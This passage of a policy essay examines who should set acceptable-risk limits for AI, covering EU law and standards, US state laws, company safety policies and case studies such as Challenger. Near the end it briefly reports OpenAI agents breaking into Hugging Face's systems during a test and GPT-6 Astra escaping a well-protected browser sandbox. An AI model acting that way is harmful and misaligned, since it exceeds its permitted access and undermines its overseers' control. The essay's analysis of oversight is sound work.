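| Court | Whether a decision was lawful, and whether somebody was wronged | Any say until somebody sues; a view beyond the case in front of it |
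| Panel of affected people | What a risk means to those who bear it, and which trade-offs they would accept | Power to bind anyone else; an agreed way to choose its members |

A decision often passes through several of these bodies, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which of them made the value judgement. The EU's AI Act is an example.

### The judgement in Article 9

The EU's legislators made some of the value judgements themselves. In the AI Act, they banned a few uses of AI and classed others as "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants. Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet a series of requirements. Under Article 9, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must manage the risks so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

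The article does not name the judge. Usually it will be the provider, because most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance.

Orwat and colleagues think the legislators missed a chance to set acceptable levels of risk centrally. The Act requires providers to tell their customers about the remaining risks. An employer who buys screening software might learn that it wrongly rejects 3 per cent of qualified applicants, and decide that this is good enough. The applicants bear the risk but take no part in the provider's or the employer's decision.

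A court or parliament that restricts a fundamental right normally has to ask whether the restriction serves the public and whether a milder measure would be enough. Orwat and colleagues expect companies to weigh the restriction against their own profits instead. They also expect a company that assesses its own product to look for ways to improve it and to neglect the option of leaving the decision to a person.

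The legislators had a reason to leave the level open, since no single number could cover exam marking, border control and medical software. But they could have set different levels for different uses, or told a regulator to do so.

### Reasonable risk reduction

In 2021, the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this sounded strict but would not work, and that providers should instead have to do what is reasonable.

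Their evidence comes from medical devices, where European law already used the phrase "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers take cost into account, much as the ALARP test does. After the change, manufacturers had to reduce every risk as far as possible, regardless of cost. The bodies that certify devices then said they were unsure where to stop, because a manufacturer can always add one more precaution. Some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document. Judgements about cost remained, but the strict wording gave manufacturers a reason to hide them.

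Fraser and Bello y Villarino take their alternative from the law of negligence. To decide whether a precaution is reasonable, a court may consider how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the precaution would cost, and how much less useful it would make the activity. A speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but it would make cars nearly useless.

A hypothetical example shows why usefulness matters. A hospital's nurses fail to spot 100 urgent patients a year, and with a new AI system they would miss only 40. Another year of development would cut that to 35. If the company has to reduce the risk as far as possible before selling the system, the hospital waits a year and misses 60 more patients than it would have with the first version. The better version then misses 5 fewer patients a year than the first, so it takes 12 years to make up for the delay.

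Reasonableness can also be the stricter test. Even if a company has done everything technically possible, it would not be reasonable to sell a system whose dangers still outweigh its benefits.

The two scholars admit that people will disagree about how to weigh these factors, and that companies will tend to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. They therefore want the law to favour precaution, perhaps by adopting ALARP, and want regulators and affected groups to have a larger part in the judgement. Their argument against "as far as possible" is convincing. Their argument for reasonableness depends much more on these additions, because a company that may openly consider costs has less reason to hide its calculation but still does the calculation itself.

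The final Act combines wording from the drafts. The European Parliament's wording requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", and the member states' wording limits this to risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or information for users. Parliament had also proposed that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that experts and outside stakeholders be involved where relevant. The final text drops "reasonably" from the test for remaining risk and omits their involvement.

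### The committee that writes the standard

The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write European standards that turn the Act's general requirements into practical ones. A standard becomes a "harmonised standard" if the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it. The law then presumes that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

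The two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, does the drafting. It had 195 eligible participants in a 2025 survey, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) bulletin *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). They work in five groups, one of which handles risk management. Most experts join through their national standards body. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the blogger adamleonsmith counts another 17 organisations that have partner or liaison status and can comment on drafts. They include ETUC, the consumer group ANEC and a network of public equality bodies.

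A working group writes a draft, its editor proposes an answer to each comment, and anyone dissatisfied with an answer can ask the group to reconsider. After the Commission has looked at the draft, the national standards bodies of 34 countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment on it in a public enquiry. To pass, a draft needs the support of enough countries, with enough of the population between them.

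A formal vote on the revised text normally follows the enquiry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that AI standards which passed the enquiry could skip this vote, as an exceptional and temporary measure to save time. Any comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. Someone who objected during the enquiry to how a standard handles acceptable risk could therefore see it published unchanged, even if the objection was recognised as a good one.

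CEN and CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. It requires each provider to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It sets out a process for choosing the criteria and adds guidance on fundamental rights. The legislators had left the level of acceptable risk to be worked out later, and the committee proposes that each provider decide it.

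Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants. One accepts wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of qualified applicants, and the other accepts 5 per cent. If both justify their criteria, document them and meet them, both could comply with the standard. A qualified applicant would be five times as likely to be wrongly rejected by the second product, and nobody outside the two companies would have decided that this difference was acceptable.

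ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, is a respectable precedent for this approach because it also requires manufacturers to set their own criteria. But patients usually stand to benefit from the devices that put them at risk, while a qualified applicant gains nothing from software that rejects her. She therefore has much less reason than a patient to accept the product because the company judges that its overall benefits outweigh the risks.

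### Expertise, consensus and who is in the room

Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy or expertise to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. Most members come from technology companies, few have worked on human rights, and the bodies make little provision for anyone else to take part.

One reply is that the members know things legislators do not, such as how to test whether a data set is complete, and that the consensus procedure stops any one company from dictating the standard. The procedure does place some constraint on the committee, which had to revise its draft on quality management after the draft failed its enquiry in January 2026, by number of countries and by population, and attracted 1,288 comments. A formal vote on the new version closed in June.

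That is a good reason to trust the committee on technical questions. It is a weaker reason to trust it on value judgements, because consensus in standards work means roughly that no important interest keeps up a serious objection, and a group has to be present to object. At a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event in January, ETUC said that trade unions can influence votes only through the national bodies and do not have 34 experts to send to them. ETUC also has a formal right to give its opinion, which it said has "limited teeth". It added that only professional standardisers can afford to take part.

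The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached a similar conclusion after interviewing experts, most of whom described prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. The institute also thought that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to resolve the political questions that the Act's requirements raise. So far, the draft on risk management has confirmed that prediction.

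Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the public cannot see the committee's agendas, minutes or list of members. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman called these issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished standards, but did not decide whether this extends to the documents behind them.

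The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, wants to keep standards away from such questions altogether. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, it insists that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights. It is hard to see how a standard on screening software could be purely technical, because any definition of an error, or choice of which errors to measure, affects how well the standard protects applicants.

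Under EU law, the Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. It could use them to set maximum error rates for particular uses, after a public consultation. The Commission would still depend on companies for much of the data, but it answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss it.

Courts can correct some mistakes later. A rejected applicant may sue for discrimination before an independent judge, who has to give reasons. But the applicant first has to suspect that the software treated them unfairly, and Orwat and colleagues point out that rulings on individual cases can take years and may not apply elsewhere. Courts can also decline to decide how much risk is acceptable, as the US Supreme Court did in the benzene case.

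### The postponed deadlines

The slow progress of the standards has affected the law. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to link the start date to the availability of standards and other support. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

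Companies fairly complained about having to meet requirements that nobody had yet explained, and elected legislators approved the delay. Even so, people who apply for jobs in 2026 will have less protection than the original Act provided for, partly because a committee most of them have never heard of had not finished its work.

The risk management standard is still a draft. Finland collected comments on it until 9 July 2026, and the German enquiry ends on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. So critics who want the standard to contain actual limits can still ask for them.

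### Criteria that developers write themselves

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a different part of the Act. Providers of the most capable ones can show that they comply with their duties on large-scale risks by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups.

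The drafters of the safety chapter chose the main harms that every company signing it has to consider: chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company then defines its own acceptance criteria for each harm, normally as measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain why its criteria are appropriate, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

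This arrangement gives outsiders more influence than a policy the company writes alone. The company cannot leave out biological weapons for its own convenience, and it has to defend its criteria to the Commission's AI Office. But the code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe. Two developers could choose very different maximums, or choose tiers with no stated probability, and the AI Office would have to argue about each choice without a common limit to compare it with.

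The AI Office could develop one over time by rejecting criteria it finds too lenient. It would be better placed than a company because it has a public mandate and no models to sell. If it did this only in confidential letters, though, the public would not know what level of risk it had accepted on their behalf.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Anterola and colleagues took their $1 billion reference level for cybercrime from American state laws, which use such thresholds to define which harms count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic" risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed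 in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures. The version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 had set the first at 100 people. The governor negotiated amendments to bring the law closer to California's, so that companies would not face two sets of rules. The lower figure was not a response to new evidence about the harm done by smaller accidents.

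A legislature can reasonably choose a number such as 50 because it is round or because another state uses it, since voters can hold elected politicians responsible for the choice. Modellers don't answer to voters, so they would need better reasons for choosing it.

But these legislatures settled only part of the question. SB 53 does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "material", and it requires developers to describe the thresholds they use. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a model contributes to 60 deaths might count, for example, while a 1 in a million chance might not. The definition also leaves out some large harms. A model could contribute to 100 separate incidents with 40 deaths each, or 4,000 deaths in total, without causing a catastrophe in the legal sense.

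New York's 2025 bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, so a court might have had to decide how much risk was reasonable. California's law contains no such ban, and New York amended its bill to follow California's. Developers in both states must tell the public how they make their decisions. People can then criticise the level of risk a developer accepts, but they have no direct way to change it.

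### An industry standards body

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN coverage cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

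Other proposals from the same weeks would bring outsiders into the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted independent evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require such evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

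An evaluator with full access can find out what a model does and whether the company keeps its promises, but somebody still has to decide which results should stop a release. If the companies choose the pass mark together, the public will get a consistent standard and some protection from the least careful company, but a group that profits from releasing models will have chosen the level of risk.

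FINRA is a private body, but its authority comes from the government rather than from its members. Federal law requires most stockbrokers to join such an organisation, and its rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. A customer who thinks those rules favour brokers can complain to a public agency. An AI body with the same structure would have a reasonable claim to set limits. Without that legal basis and government oversight, it could offer companies advice and test results, but it would have no mandate from the people at risk.

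Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants agreed ways of measuring, a channel for reporting failed checks, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibility. All of these would make a limit more effective once someone had set it.

### Provisional limits and democratic ones

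Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies setting these limits at all. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and their paper is mainly about military uses of AI. They argue that a society must deliberate democratically about how much harm to human life it will accept. Governments have not organised this deliberation for AI, so developers and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision.

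Chauncey Starr, who had tried to infer acceptable risk from accident statistics, thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk, and that letting experts make the decision is a sign of autocracy. He also thought that the type of government affects how people add up harm. One way of counting treats a person disabled for a year as worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, while another treats the two as equal. Starr thought that autocracies and armies tend to count the total harm to society, while democracies also consider the harm to each individual. If he was right, changing who decides could change the safety limit even if the evidence stayed the same.

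The history of America's older safety limits is less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest when they write that broad deliberation largely produced them. Two cancer researchers proposed the first figure for a "virtually safe" dose, and officials later changed it. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, though he could reply that recommending a limit is different from imposing one. The officials who adopted such figures also worked for agencies that legislatures had created and courts could overrule, and an AI company can't claim the same public authority or oversight.

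Their argument is strongest where a limit already exists. A nuclear reactor's operator has to meet the same limits after adding an AI system to the control room. A developer's belief that the country must adopt AI quickly doesn't entitle it to relax them. The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that might help an amateur make a weapon, because no public body has set a limit for that risk.

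Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define risk thresholds, but they still want companies to define them now. A company with a finished model has to decide what to do with it before regulators act, and it will probably decide less consistently without a threshold. Company thresholds would also give regulators at least something to improve on.

But provisional limits can easily become permanent. The EU's code and California's law both require developers to write their own criteria, much as several companies were already doing. Those criteria also reflect the risks the companies chose to focus on. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that companies' lists of AI risks often serve their operational needs, and that treating risk as an objective property of a model draws attention away from people's rights. A regulator who starts from such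 a list may never consider the harms missing from it.

A company could reduce this danger by giving its threshold an expiry date, publishing the reasons for it, and promising to adopt any stricter limit that a public body sets. These measures would make it easier for someone else to take over the decision, but they would not give the company the authority to decide for everyone.

### Asking the public

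Few exercises have asked ordinary people to choose a level of risk directly. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu did so for driverless cars in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They surveyed 499 people, asking some about driverless cars and others about cars with human drivers. Respondents judged whether different frequencies of traffic deaths were acceptable. The researchers worked out how the share who accepted a risk changed with its size.

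In one survey, driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the same share of respondents to accept driverless and human-driven cars. But for half of the respondents to accept driverless cars, the risk had to be about a hundred times lower than the existing risk on the roads. A regulator could cite the survey for either figure. Choosing between them means deciding how many people have to accept a risk before it is imposed on the rest.

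The survey also recorded people's immediate answers, without any discussion of the harm a stricter limit might cause. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and cars five times as safe could replace them now. Waiting ten years for cars a hundred times as safe would lead to 8,000 additional deaths in the meantime. Some respondents might have changed their minds if they had considered this, and others might still have preferred the stricter limit because they did not want to be killed by a machine.

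A citizens' panel could give its members that information and time to argue about it. The organisers could choose members by lot so that the panel resembled the population. The panel could then question engineers, road safety campaigners and people injured in crashes. The organisers would have to decide whether pedestrians should have extra seats, since they bear the risk without riding. For AI models used worldwide, they would also have to decide which countries' citizens to invite.

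Such a panel would be good at finding out which reasons survive discussion among people with no commercial interest in the outcome, but it could not bind the millions who did not take part. A legislature could give the panel's conclusions some force by promising in advance to adopt them or explain publicly why it had not.

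## What happens to a threshold once it is in use

After somebody sets a threshold, other people have to apply it while dealing with deadlines, budgets and critics. Historians, sociologists and statisticians have studied how organisations use numbers under that kind of pressure, and many of their findings are discouraging. Their criticisms bear on the main defence of numerical limits, which is that a company that fixes a limit before seeing the results cannot so easily reason its way to a convenient answer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had to decide what to do when their own safety rules became burdensome to follow.

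### Numbers as an answer to distrust

In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, the historian Theodore Porter (2007) argues that agencies adopt impersonal, numerical rules because outsiders distrust their officials, rather than because calculation is more accurate than judgement.

His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. Early in the twentieth century, most people accepted the Corps' figures on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, that changed around 1940, when electricity companies and railways began to attack the figures. The Corps then fell out with the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation. When negotiations over common methods failed, the agencies looked to economic theory to justify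 the methods they had improvised.

The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the Corps to compare benefits with costs formally. Porter, quoted in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), considers the act a heroic attempt by Congress to control "its own bad habits".

The choice of method could decide whether a project went ahead. Suppose two agencies have the same engineering data for a dam that costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. The agency that discounts future benefits by 3 per cent a year values them at about $129 million and builds the dam, while the one that uses 5 per cent values them at about $91 million and doesn't build it.

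If Porter is right, an organisation's use of a number may show only that it needed a defence against its critics. Officials who expect an attack will tend to prefer a rule that is easy to defend over a better one that requires judgement. But a rule that opponents can check is better than a figure they have to take on trust, because a railway company that can see the 3 per cent in writing can argue that it should be 5 per cent.

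Such arguments may never end, though. A Cato Institute article on flood control in the Chehalis Basin, in Washington state, reports that cost-benefit analysis failed to calm a century-old dispute and contributed to the deadlock. The article presents the basin as typical, but one case cannot establish that.

### Who checks a number

*Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) is about decisions where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". When little is uncertain and little is at stake, routine applied science is good enough. Harder cases need a professional's trained judgement, such as a surgeon's. Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that when either the uncertainty or the stakes are very high, experts alone cannot assure the quality of the evidence. They say everyone with a stake in the decision should help to check that evidence, as an "extended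 peer community".

They also devised a notation, NUSAP, that shows how good a number is. It has five parts: the numeral, its unit, its spread, an assessment of its reliability, and its pedigree, meaning how people produced it. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of the harm that AI adds to cybercrime would have the numeral 67.9 and the unit "billion dollars a year". The spread would be at least 13.6 to 135.8, the reliability low, and the pedigree mostly guesswork. A reader who saw all five parts would be less likely to trust the estimate to one decimal place.

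Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that many studies of industrial risk use experts' guesses as inputs, and that modellers sometimes check one untestable model against another. That is a good reason to want more checking, but it doesn't show that outsiders would do it well.

Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) has better evidence. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep from there. Officials expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but on some farms they lasted until 2012. Government scientists had assumed the soil would lock the caesium away, as clay does, but much of the hill soil was acid peat, and grass kept absorbing caesium from it. The farmers Wynne interviewed knew a great deal about the local land and how sheep graze on it, but the scientists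 had made little use of that knowledge.

The farmers were useful because they knew the hills, but most people exposed to the risks of an AI model have no comparable knowledge of it. Well-funded interests can also dominate a broad group as easily as a narrow one. Outsiders are probably better at asking where a number came from than at recalculating it, and asking may be enough if the number began as a guess.

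### What calculation leaves out

In *Technologies of Humility*, Sheila Jasanoff (2003) worries about the questions that nobody asks once experts have begun to calculate, including who will suffer if a technology fails, how to live with ignorance, and whether the technology's aims are worthwhile. She proposes organised ways to examine how people have framed the problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and what everyone can learn from experience.

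Her evidence includes disasters that surprised confident institutions, among them the Bhopal chemical leak, Chernobyl and "mad cow" disease. These are good evidence that experts overestimated their control, but weaker evidence that calculation was to blame or that a broader discussion would have prevented any of them.

Limits in use offer more direct support. The FAA leaves some evacuation equipment out of its probability limits because nobody can do the calculation, and American nuclear regulators left sabotage out of their 1983 goals for a similar reason. But the FAA covers that equipment with design requirements, which shows how to answer Jasanoff. A number does little to narrow the discussion if officials keep a list of what it omits and address those dangers another way.

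That answer doesn't help with her question about aims. Whether anyone should build a more powerful AI model is a separate question from when to add safeguards to it. Staff whose job is to apply a capability threshold have little occasion to ask whether the model should be built.

### False precision

In a 2020 manifesto on mathematical models, published in *Nature*, the statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to examine their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, admit whose interests shaped the model, consider what effects the numbers will have once published, and acknowledge what nobody knows.

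One of their examples is the US government's model for assessing a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The model had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to predict safety for a million years. But estimates of how long water would take to seep down to the waste differed by a factor of 1,000, so the detail elsewhere in the model added very little.

Saltelli also objects to the usual way of testing assumptions, which is to vary one at a time. Suppose an analyst estimates expected harm by multiplying three inputs, each of which could be three times too high or too low. Varying them one at a time gives a range from one third to three times the original estimate. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be 27 times higher or lower. Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed in 2010 that, with ten inputs, the one-at-a-time method stays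 within a region that contains only 0.25 per cent of the possible combinations.

The factor of 27 overstates the uncertainty, because independent errors partly cancel. If each input's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent range for the product runs from about a seventh of the estimate to seven times it. That is still more than twice as wide in each direction as the range the analyst first reported.

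Reporting a wide range is honest, but if the limit lies inside it, a company that wants to proceed can quote the lower end. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the middle or the upper end of the range must be below the limit.

### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

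Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test was running. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

A target can be useful even when people game it. English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times to less than eight minutes. Yet England's services came much closer to the target than those in Wales, where missing it had milder consequences. The pressure to meet the target seems to have both distorted the records and improved the service.

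A test can also stop working without anyone cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, where a model may have seen the test material during training (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Future models may train on those too, so the replacement will also go out of date.

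On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

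Better models have lower perplexity. To calculate it, a tester takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text that actually came next, then divides 1 by the result. If the model gave one piece a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely pieces each time.

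A model's perplexity depends on how the developer's software divides up the text. A model with a perplexity of 16 per word would have a perplexity of 4 per piece if the software split each word in two, even though its predictions were no better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories will find their perplexity figures hard to compare. He also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

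The second weakness could matter more if perplexity became a limit, because a developer close to the limit could focus on reasoning and produce a much more capable model without crossing it. OpenAI would reduce this danger by also using other evaluations. Its published figures come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, so for now people have to accept them, much as they once accepted the Corps' figures.

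According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Brockman concede that interpreting the criteria will take some judgement and that laboratories alone should not decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in his own appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers at NASA, the US space agency. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

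Past flights made the managers' figure hard to believe. About 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. NASA later estimated the risk on the earliest flights at roughly 1 in 10, so even the engineers may have been too optimistic.

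The engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while those at the manufacturer estimated it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's management again put it at 1 in 100,000.

Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying, which would fit Porter's account of numbers produced for a sceptical audience. Or they may have believed the figure because they hardly talked to their engineers.

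He also described how the standard for a safe flight had slipped. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier missions, and each flight that survived made the next one seem acceptable. The design allowed for no erosion, but when a seal eroded a third of the way through, officials claimed a "safety factor of three".

NASA relied mainly on engineering reviews that did not calculate the probability of an accident, although the case is often cited as a warning against numbers. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in 1989 that the agency had turned away from such calculations after an Apollo-era estimate put astronauts' chance of reaching the Moon and returning safely below 5 per cent. No one ever used the figure of 1 in 100,000 as a limit to test the shuttle against. If NASA had compared the engineers' and managers' estimates before the launch, somebody would have had to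 explain why they differed by a factor of 1,000.

### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

NASA had no fixed limit on the risk of losing a crew, so the shuttle case cannot show whether setting one in advance would have restrained its managers. Anthropic did set conditions in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In an earlier statement, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic accepted that this could mean pausing the training of more powerful models. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge that Anthropic would pause even if other companies carried on. It also dropped the category for cyberattacks.

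Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. Second, the US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and crossing a threshold had not prompted it to act. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

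The company could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher safeguards so they were easy to meet. It declined because that would have gone against the policy's purpose. It now lists what it will do regardless of what its rivals do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

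These are serious reasons, and a promise that cannot be kept is not useful. But the old policy called for a pause if Anthropic could not meet the safeguards. Anthropic changed the policy before it had reached the higher levels, where keeping the pledge would have been hardest. Better evaluations might have clarified the ambiguous thresholds, but they would not have changed the government's priorities or the behaviour of competitors. The announcement did not mention the cyber category, so it gave no reason for that change.

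Commentators disagree about how binding the pledge ever was. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the new version relied on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself, but credited the company with admitting the change openly.

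The old policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 the company applied the stricter safeguards without proof that a model had crossed the threshold. So the policy worked when the safeguards were not too burdensome. A limit that a company can rewrite will restrain it only while rewriting seems worse than complying. Publishing the limit makes it somewhat harder to rewrite, because people complain when the company changes it.

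### Adjusting to rivals

Other companies have loosened their wording with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's policies. Google DeepMind replaced its example of dangerously fast AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also added a provision allowing it to consider how much risk a model adds compared with its competitors' models. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and changed this to "may notify". Neither company published clear reasons for these changes. The companies may have strengthened their internal practices at the same time, but outsiders had no way to tell.

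The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes a reasonable case for clauses that let a company lower its limit because of rivals. It argues that if a careful company keeps to a fixed threshold while others release similar models with weaker safeguards, the company loses business and the public may be no safer. This is a better argument for a common limit than for letting each company lower its own. Anthropic's May 2025 policy at least required that if the company lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

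### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

The defence is stronger in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

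OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited group of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI therefore delayed a valuable product and restricted part of it, broadly as an outsider would have expected from its written policy.

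The threshold may not be the only reason OpenAI slowed down. In July, agents running on another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. The company might have slowed down after such an embarrassment even without a policy. In August, when a model was approaching the top threshold, the company was also rewriting the policy, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

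OpenAI used benchmark scores to help classify Astra, but the scores did not determine the classification. One of the two ways to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" is to exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems, and no score on ExploitBench or its replacement corresponds to "many". OpenAI also relied on experts, who watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system. Few people would dispute the result, but OpenAI's staff had to judge that these successes met the definition.

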